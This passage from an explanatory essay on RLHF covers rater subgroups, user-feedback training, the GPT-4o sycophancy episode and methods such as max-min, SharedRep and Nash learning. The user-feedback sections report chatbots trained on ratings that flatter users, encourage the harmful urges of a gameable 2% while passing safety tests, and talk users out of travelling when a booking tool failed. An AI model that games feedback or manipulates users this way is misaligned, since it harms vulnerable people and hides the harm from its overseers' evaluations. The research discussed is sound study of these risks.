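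There may also be a limit that extra comparisons can't overcome. *Near-Optimal Comparison Based Clustering* (2020), which is about grouping items instead of people, cites a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can recover many more than √*n* equal clusters among *n* items. If the same held for raters, an efficient algorithm could find about 100 groups of 100 people in a pool of 10,000, but probably not 1,000 groups of ten.

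#### Groups that don't exist

Both approaches can also find groups that don't exist. If an analyst asks for five groups, the model returns five, even if opinions vary smoothly with no natural divisions. The estimate for a small group can fit its members' random errors. The alternating procedure can also give different answers depending on the starting guess. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) reports that allowing for two groups helped in its tests, but allowing for three or five gave worse results, perhaps because some groups were too small or the fit was spurious.

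An analyst can guard against finding groups that aren't real by hiding some of each rater's answers while fitting the groups. If the groups are real, knowing which one a rater belongs to should help predict the hidden answers. The same groups should also reappear when the fitting is repeated from different starting guesses. A small group that fails these checks may still exist, but the data don't provide good evidence for it.

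Developers can sometimes benefit from knowing which answers came from the same person, even without identifying any groups. Shirali and colleagues found that if each comparison is linked to just one other comparison by the same person, a training method can make an approximate correction towards average benefit.

### Fitting a spread of scores

Existing datasets often have no repeats, no abstentions and no rater IDs. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for this situation. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one, to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. One version fits a bell curve to each response, with

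chance of choosing *a* over *b* = Φ((mean *a* − mean *b*) ÷ √(variance *a* + variance *b*))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. It is 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. Training finds the curves that make the recorded choices most probable.

Distributional preference learning can use a response's win rates against different rivals to infer how widely its scores vary. Suppose a response has a mean score of 5, and two rivals have means of 3 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the response's standard deviation is also 0.5, it beats the weaker rival 99.8% of the time and the stronger one 0.2% of the time. If its standard deviation is 4, the figures are 69% and 31%. A response that sometimes loses to poor rivals and sometimes beats excellent ones probably appeals to some raters more than others. This is compatible with Saravanan and colleagues' proof, which concerns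 what can be learned from the choices without further assumptions, because distributional preference learning assumes that scores have a particular kind of distribution.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with a measure called *r*²:

*r*² = variance of the mean scores ÷ (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

The measure is close to 1 if the responses explain nearly all the variation in scores, and lower if hidden context explains more of it. It was tested on Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When the two sets were pooled, the hidden context was which instruction each rater had followed. A second version of the method uses probabilities for a fixed set of scores instead of a bell curve.

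| Training data | *r*² with bell curves | *r*² with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowered *r*² in both versions, so the method detected a hidden difference the researchers knew about. But an *r*² value means little by itself, since 0.53 came from pooled data in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. *r*² also depends on which responses are in the dataset. If the average variance within responses is 1 and the variance of the means is 4, *r*² is 0.8. Removing the best and worst responses might lower the variance of the means to 1, and *r*² would then fall to 0.5 even though raters disagree no more than before.

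Developers can't tell from the spread who disagrees or why. A standard deviation of 1.4 could mean that 2% of raters value a response 10 units less than everyone else, or that half of them value it 2.8 units less than the other half. It could also come from careless answers, because hidden context includes momentary mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore advise developers to read the responses with the widest spreads and work out what might be dividing raters. This is probably the method's best use for a small subgroup, because it helps developers choose which responses to examine.

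They also tried using the ranges automatically, by scoring each response by the low end of its range, and tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Scoring by the bottom 1% of the range reduced that to 20% with bell curves and 13% with fixed scores, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by about two percentage points.

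This caution protects people from answers that some raters consider harmful, but it can hurt a minority that needs a divisive answer. In the financial-aid example, the low end is −1 for including the information and 0 for omitting it, so a cautious developer would omit it.

### When inconsistent raters have different views

An analyst who can link each rater's answers may be tempted to remove raters who contradict themselves. Some contradictions are hard to defend. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. For three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points.

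Their analysis of filtering used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They split the raters at the median level of inconsistency. The less consistent half was considerably more permissive, giving harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

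The researchers then drew samples of five raters and took the majority's verdict, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with samples from everyone, samples from only the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and samples from only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The paper's figure of 18.6% for changed verdicts may combine the two counts, since 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, keeping only the consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

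Whether the filter removed noise or a viewpoint depends on how inconsistency was measured. PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy. They measured a rater's inconsistency as the variance of those ratings divided by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings.

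Suppose two people each use the whole scale across the dataset. On five privacy prompts, one gives 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90, while the other gives 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95. The measure counts the second person as much less consistent. But that person may have judged each prompt by its severity, while the first treated everything about privacy as harmful. A filter based on this measure could remove raters who distinguish between prompts and keep those who apply blanket rules. The inconsistent raters were more permissive on average, which fits this explanation well.

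But carelessness could produce the same pattern. If someone thinks a prompt deserves a rating of 80 but answers at random half the time, their average falls to about 65. Random answers pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, so careless raters will seem permissive about seriously harmful prompts and strict about harmless ones. An analyst could check for this by looking at the two kinds of prompt separately.

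Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, income, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter is unlikely to have excluded the views of one demographic group. It could still have excluded the views of people who share an outlook. People who work in computer security, for example, might judge questions about hacking alike whatever their age or politics.

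It would be fairer to filter raters by how consistently they answer exact repeats of the same prompts. If permissive raters give the same answers each time, removing them removes a viewpoint, but if their answers vary, it mostly removes noise. Until someone runs that test, developers should publish results with all raters, without the inconsistent ones, and with an equal number removed at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models trained on the remaining data.

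### An order of checks

The easiest checks use data that a developer already has, and the later ones are worth running only if the earlier ones suggest a lasting division among raters.

| Step | Check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fit a spread of scores and read the responses with the widest spreads | Anonymous comparisons, with each response facing varied opponents |
| 2 | Compare known groups and run the removal test | Rater IDs, and demographic details if raters agree to give them |
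| 3 | Measure how many people have no preference | Buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" |
| 4 | Separate lasting disagreement from passing error | Some questions that several raters answer and the same raters answer again later |
| 5 | Look for groups, then test them on hidden answers | Dozens of linked answers per rater, on questions that divide opinion |
| 6 | Find out what divides the groups | Written reasons or interviews |

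Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items in step 4, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Judging individual raters' consistency requires at least 15–20 repeats from each. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

With that design, the developer could measure how often annotators disagree with themselves but not how often they disagree with each other, because each of the 10,000 items has only one annotator. Having a second annotator judge the 500 repeated items would cost another $250. The developer could then estimate persistent disagreement among these five people, but would need to recruit many more to have a realistic chance of finding a 2% subgroup.

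## Training chatbots on pooled user feedback

Paid annotators are expensive, but a company with a popular chatbot can also collect ratings from its users for free. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, send a heart, or come back the next day. These signals come from real conversations, and users may know better than any annotator whether an answer helped them. But the users who send these signals are an unusual pool of raters.

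### How users differ from paid raters

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages did. Hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often sent them to end a conversation warmly. The training data labelled all messages without a heart as not loved, so it did not distinguish a user who read a useful answer and moved on from one who disliked the answer.

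Meta then used the predicted hearts as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on live users. Giving hearts a large weight raised their number by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual company. This version of the chatbot was also more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and scored 16% lower on Meta's measure of helpfulness. It said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving, because farewells had attracted hearts in the training data.

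Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, so a small group that rates often can outweigh everyone else. Suppose 5% of users want flattery and rate 10% of their conversations, while the other 95% prefer a balanced answer and rate 0.5% of theirs. If each of 100,000 users has one conversation, the 5% who want flattery supply 500 ratings, a majority, and everyone else supplies 475. Paid raters choose to take the job, but after that they judge whatever the developer gives them.

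Users also rate answers about their own lives. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user and the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points for Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 for visitors to Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Meta's Community Alignment annotators, so the general preference for agreement was weak. But when a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points for Arena's visitors, 3.4 for the crowdworkers and −2.3 for the Community Alignment annotators. The three groups judged different conversations, which may explain part of the difference between them.

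Finally, a chatbot can often tell what kind of user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation and then rate the answers themselves, so training on their feedback can teach the model to please different users in different ways.

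### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. In its fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

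Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one. The results were favourable, as were those of most of the automated tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the required checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the test users seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the release was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April.

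*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with OpenAI employees. Test users were more likely to return to the new version daily, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to it. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman said as much when he complained about the "last couple of" updates.

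OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It added that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

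Neither account shows whether a small subgroup drove the signal. OpenAI didn't publish how many people supplied the ratings, how unevenly they clicked, or what happened to the result without the most active of them. At least three explanations fit what it did publish:

- Most users slightly preferred a more flattering answer.
- A small group loved the flattery and clicked far more than everyone else.
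- Users enjoyed each flattering answer when they read it but would have tired of them within weeks.

Some evidence suggests a broad effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people prefer sycophantic models and trust them more. The rise in daily returns also suggests a broad effect, because that figure counts each person at most once a day, however often they click. But a small group could still have caused the rise, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it was.

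The complaints that led to the rollback were not a representative sample either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update. In this case a few vocal users seem to have noticed a real fault that did not show up in the averages, but no one could have known they were right just from how loudly they complained.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues gave the first controlled demonstration that training on user feedback can produce harm aimed at a small minority. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using a language model to play the users and rate the chatbot's answers. After each round of conversations, the training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

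In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs or steal. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The other users seemed independent and rewarded responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result also held when the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

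Simplifying the incentives shows why 2% is enough. Suppose every user gives a thumbs-up to the kind of answer they like and a thumbs-down to the other kind.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone's harmful urges | 2% |
| Gives everyone responsible advice | 98% |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 100% |

A chatbot that can't tell users apart does best by giving everyone responsible advice. If it can tell them apart, it gains two more points, all from harmful encouragement. A developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement.

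Standard safety tests might not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged even when all users were gameable, and when 2% were gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's. This is probably because general test questions seldom contain the clues that trigger the behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the harm also had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. But in a setting where a flight-booking tool always failed, the chatbot trained with this filter stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

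The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it happens in practice, because no real people took part. The researchers decided that gameable users would reward encouragement and gave them recognisable traits. Real vulnerable users vary and may be harder to recognise. Real users also rate very few messages, so 2% of them might supply almost no feedback, or most of it. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers.

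#### Evidence from real ratings

Some real users seem to reward harmful answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. All three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average conversation.

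The rate was also above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements, often with signs of regret. Users evidently give lower ratings when they can see the harm, but someone who has accepted a delusion may be satisfied with the conversation. These ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

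Such ratings don't always carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers by its scores did little to change the rate of disempowering ones. A broader set of training goals can apparently offset some of the effect of user approval, though in this test it didn't make disempowering answers much rarer.

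#### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) qualifies the finding about targeting. The researchers trained an emotional-support chatbot on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other readers judged who was at fault.

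When users' wishes were hidden during training, the chatbot became more likely to tell everyone that they were in the right. The original model said this to 34% of the people at fault, and the figure rose by 3–4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training pool. The chatbot also said this more often to people who were not at fault, so it distinguished the two groups as well as before but applied a lower threshold to both. Among people at fault, asking to be told if they were wrong made little difference. Endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who made no request.

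When the chatbot had access to each user's wishes during training, it behaved much as Williams and colleagues had found. At least 96% of the time, it told users who wanted validation that they were in the right, whether or not they were. It became stricter with users who were at fault and had other goals.

Whether the chatbot can recognise a group's members matters a great deal when the group is small. If the trend continued in a straight line down to a 2% share, hidden validation-seekers would raise endorsement of people at fault by less than one point. (The smallest nonzero share that Zhang and colleagues tested was 12%.) Their preference would be diluted, and every user would bear a little of the harm. A 2% group that the chatbot can recognise could get an entirely different service, and its members would bear nearly all of the harm themselves.

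Commercial chatbots probably fall somewhere between these cases. In the hidden version of the experiment, a user's opening message was a poor guide to what they wanted. Products that remember past conversations have much more information about each user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The models received that description when they were answering, so the result doesn't show that they had learned to exploit such information from user ratings.

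Both experiments used small models and simulated users, and Zhang and colleagues' results varied considerably between training runs. But both experiments found that standard tests can miss the change. None of this work shows a commercial chatbot learning from user ratings to single out vulnerable people.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models had incorporated what people liked about GPT-4o, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose it each day.

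Most ChatGPT users could no longer choose GPT-4o. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, the model was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. The 0.1% therefore measures how many people were paying, knew where to find the model and picked it that day, rather than how many preferred it.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published two weeks after the retirement, reports more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. The notice didn't say which total the 0.1% referred to, so estimates of how many people it represents vary widely.

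| 0.1% of what? | People choosing GPT-4o each day | As a share of 50 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million subscribers | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 million daily users | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 800 million weekly users | 800,000 | 1.6% |
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 1.8% |

The news site AIChief gave the estimate of 800,000. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) used an estimate of daily users and arrived at 100,000. The higher figure multiplies a daily share by a weekly total, which overstates the daily number if the 0.1% referred to that day's users. But a daily number misses people who used the model less often. If 100,000 people chose it on an average day and each did so twice a week, 350,000 would have used it in a week. The number was probably somewhere between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand,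 and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

The protests don't settle the number either. The Journal reports that more than 20,000 people signed over half a dozen petitions, but some may have signed several. According to The Decoder, a researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep the model, though the share of people may differ. Some users objected for other reasons, and OpenAI mentioned creative work as one.

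#### A small group and a group at risk

People also said GPT-4o's users were in danger. According to the Journal, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Altman had said in October that some users really loved the model and that it was harming others. By February, there were 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users. But one user told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist feared that removing it could lead to suicides.

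The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. This count is hard to interpret because GPT-4o had been the default model for hundreds of millions of people, so most cases would probably involve it even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. Direct comparisons are better evidence. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged answers to difficult conversations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

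That is a good reason to think the newer model is safer, but the 0.1% figure doesn't strengthen it. Having few users limits both how many people can lose a companion and how many the older model can harm from then on. The figure doesn't show how much each person stands to lose or gain, or whether the people who loved the model were also the ones it harmed. To find out, OpenAI would have had to follow the older model's remaining users before and after the change. It would still have had to decide how much weight to give an attachment that the product helped to create.

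### Emotional use and signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published a report estimating what percentage of users show signs of serious distress or dependence. The table uses those percentages, which Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
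| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. For suicide, the message column also includes signs that are less explicit than those in the user column. All the estimates depend on software that looks for rare events, so even small error rates matter. If the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, that would be about 400,000 people. It also misses some people in distress.

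The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, since some people in any population this large will be ill. A weekly estimate doesn't show whether the same people are counted each week. Over a year, 560,000 a week could mean only slightly more than 560,000 people in persistent trouble, or many millions who each had one bad week.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined data from ChatGPT with a month-long trial of 981 people. It found that the heaviest users' conversations contained more emotional content. In the trial, a few people used ChatGPT far more than the study required, and they were more likely than others to report worse emotional well-being than at the start. MIT Media Lab cautions that these links are not causal. Lonely or unhappy people may use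 a chatbot more, and heavy use may also make them unhappier.

The study warns that effects on a small population "may not be noticeable when averaging" across the whole platform. But OpenAI's percentages may understate how widespread some psychiatric risks are. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5–15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Constant validation could harm this group, while the 0.07% are people already showing signs of an emergency.

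### What average satisfaction can show

Suppose 90% of ratings are positive, and an update makes the 0.15% of users with heightened attachment switch all their ratings from positive to negative. If these users rate as often as everyone else, the average falls to 89.85%. A company would need about 630,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop this small. If only one message in 1,000 received a rating, collecting them would take 630 million messages per version. A slight improvement in everyone else's ratings would also cancel out the drop.

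An update can matter a lot to a few people without affecting average preferences. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that helps the chatbot notice warning signs building up over time. Its rate of safe responses improved by 50% in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The update also introduced notes on earlier warning signs, and in ordinary conversations users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. A company that chose updates only by average preference would have had no reason to adopt this one.

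A high average limits how many people can be unhappy. If 99% of a representative sample of users are satisfied, no group larger than about 1% can be wholly dissatisfied. Thumbs-up ratings support a weaker claim, because they come only from users who chose to click. They also can't rule out harm to people who are satisfied, such as Williams and colleagues' gameable users or the Claude users who approved of conversations that had misled them. A separate satisfaction score for those users would also have been high. To find the worst-affected users, a company has to measure what happens to them, through clinical review, follow-up surveys and tests of the kinds of conversations most likely to hurt vulnerable people.

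## Training methods that keep subgroups' preferences apart

Once a developer knows that some users need a different answer, it has to decide how far other people's ratings should count against them. That depends on why it asked for ratings in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- Extension. Raters apply the developer's own standards to more cases than the developer has time to judge.
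- Evidence. Raters help the developer find something out, which may be a fact or what a community thinks.
- Authority. Raters decide on behalf of the public they represent, and the developer has reason to follow them even when it disagrees.

Averaging suits extension because disagreement among raters is then mostly error. It also suits many questions of fact. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But a majority can easily miss a harm that only a few people have experienced, so for questions about such harms Coyne recommends a wide range of raters instead of a pool that mirrors the population.

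Averaging ratings is a poor way to represent what a community thinks. If 70% of people find a joke harmless and 30% find it offensive, an accurate answer includes both views, and keeping only the majority's verdict discards the disagreement. When raters have authority, majority rule is the usual starting point. Coyne notes that it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others, so the defense is weaker for a subgroup that loses every time.

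Real projects differ in the role they give raters. The InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, which is extension. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. Some projects combine the roles in ways that defeat their purpose, such as recruiting varied raters to learn about different harms and then averaging their judgements. Coyne recommends a separate training process for each quality. The developer would choose the tone, knowledgeable raters would judge medical facts, community standards would determine what is offensive, and a representative group would decide on political controversies.

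### Max-min training

Max-min training aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced it for chatbots in 2024. The developer divides raters into groups, fits a reward model to each group's comparisons, and trains the chatbot to maximise

the lowest value, over all groups, of (average reward for the group − penalty weight × distance from the reference model)

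The max-min formula doesn't include a group's size, so in theory it protects a group of 2% as much as a group of 60%. In practice, size affects how well the developer knows what the group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on film reviews in which the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before max-min training served it nearly as well as the majority.

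Each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. If a 1% group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model's error will be about ten times as large as the majority's. The chatbot is then trained to satisfy a poor estimate of what the group wants.

#### Borrowing data from other groups

Mukherjee and colleagues propose SharedRep-RLHF as a remedy. It assumes that all groups care about the same few features of a response, such as length or correctness, but weight them differently. Everyone's comparisons help the model learn the features, so a small group's own comparisons are needed only to estimate its weights. The chatbot's training then follows the max-min rule as before.

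The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted short answers, while the minority mainly wanted answers that used guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards would have given 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, SharedRep |
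|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep did better for small minorities on both tasks, but worse on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. The max-min scores for mathematics also fell when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, although more data should have helped, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. Software simulated both groups, so the results don't show how much real communities have in common. The method should help least when a minority cares about something that nobody else reacts to, because the other groups' comparisons contain no information about it.

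#### When a badly measured group decides

Max-min training favors whichever group appears to be worst off. With many small groups, that may be the group whose score was most underestimated by chance. Suppose 20 groups are equally well off and each group's estimated score has a standard error of 0.5. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 0.9 too low, and the chatbot will serve that group better and the other 19 worse.

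Collecting more data helps identify the worst-off group, but slowly if another group is almost as badly off. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, halving the gap between the two groups can multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 16. A developer could set a minimum group size, but that would exclude the small groups that max-min training is supposed to protect.

Max-min training can give a group too much power even when its preferences are measured perfectly. If 1% of users are unhappy with any chatbot that discusses contraception, the training could put their wishes ahead of everyone else's. A floor on each group's welfare, like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues tested, is less drastic because the developer can still maximise total benefit once every group has reached the floor.

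### Why the zero point matters

A more basic objection is that comparisons may not show which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards gives a well-defined target.

The proof starts from the fact that choices depend only on gaps between scores. If a developer adds 100 to every score in one group's reward model, the model predicts the same choices as before. The data can't distinguish the two versions, so a sound rule for combining the groups should rank the responses the same way with both. Shirali and colleagues show that the gap between two responses' combined scores must therefore depend only on the gap within each group, and that these gaps must combine by addition. Weighted sums meet this requirement, but taking the lowest score does not, nor does multiplying people's benefits together, another common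 measure of social welfare.

The financial-aid example shows how much this can matter. Including the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 10. The table shows three ways to set the zero point, all of which fit the same choices. It leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| What counts as zero for each group | Majority's value with / without the information | Minority's value with / without it | How often max-min training includes it |
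|---|---|---|---|
| The response without the information | −1 / 0 | 10 / 0 | Never |
| The average of the two responses | −0.5 / 0.5 | 5 / −5 | 50% |
| The group's preferred response | −1 / 0 | 0 / −10 | 91% |

With the first zero point, the majority becomes the worst-off group as soon as the chatbot includes the information, so max-min training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. With the last zero point, low-income students are 10 units short of what they could have when the information is left out, so the chatbot learns to include it often enough that both groups fall short by the same 0.91 units. In all three rows, including the information gives an average benefit 1.2 units higher than leaving it out.

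Mukherjee and colleagues reply that their assumptions about the form of the reward model make comparisons between groups well defined. These assumptions remove the mathematical ambiguity by fixing the zero point, but the raters' choices provide no evidence that it is the right one.

A better reply is to choose the zero point explicitly. The last row measures each group's regret, which is how far a response scores below the group's favorite. Adding 100 to all of a group's scores leaves its regret unchanged. The proof doesn't exclude this approach because it covers only rules that combine the scores of one response at a time. The drawback is that a group's regret depends on which responses are available, as a Borda count does.

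#### What averaging by group requires

Standard training pools everyone's choices and then fits one set of scores to them, which can give a different result from a weighted average of each group's rewards. Shirali and colleagues give the example of a response that 90% of users slightly prefer to the alternative, by 0.5 units, and that the other 10% find offensive and value 10.5 units less. Standard training favours this response, even though the weighted average of the two groups' rewards is lower for it than for the alternative.

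Averaging avoids the zero-point problem, but it still requires comparing one person's units with another's. The Bradley–Terry formula derives a group's score gap from how consistently its members choose. In the financial-aid example, a minority with the break-even benefit of 4 units would reject the information about once in 56 comparisons, and a minority with a benefit of 10 about once in 22,000. A few careless clicks could therefore make the estimated benefit far too low for a group in desperate need.

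The method also requires a lot of data about raters. Shirali and colleagues found a way to train a chatbot directly towards the average if every type of user judges every pair, but their method learns only from the pairs on which all the types agree. They proved that no direct method of this kind can use the other pairs and still be sure of reaching the right answer given enough data. In the financial-aid example, the two groups would disagree on about 73% of comparisons, so most of the data would go unused. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computing and storage.

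### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback needs no information about who the raters are. Instead of scoring each response, it uses the probability that a rater would prefer one response to another. The training resembles a game between two chatbots, in which each tries to produce the response that raters prefer. The aim is a chatbot that no rival can beat on average:

choose the chatbot that maximises its win rate against its strongest possible opponent

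Nash learning handles circular preferences well. Suppose a third of people rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Each response beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Nash learning gives each response a third of the time, because a chatbot that always gave the same response, such as *a*, would lose to one that always gave *c*.

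However, if one response beats every other, Nash learning always gives that response. In the earlier example with three colours, the chatbot would always choose blue, which beats the other two colours, while standard training chooses red. In the financial-aid example, the response without the information wins 58.5% of comparisons, so a Nash-trained chatbot would never include the information unless a penalty kept the chatbot close to the reference model.

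*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. It proves that Nash learning produces a mix of responses if and only if no response beats all the others, and that such a winner is unlikely under the paper's probabilistic model of how people rank responses. The conclusion seems too optimistic for a dispute with two sides, because one side always wins unless they are exactly tied. When preferences are circular, the resulting mix also needn't reflect the size of any group.

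#### Matching the size of each group

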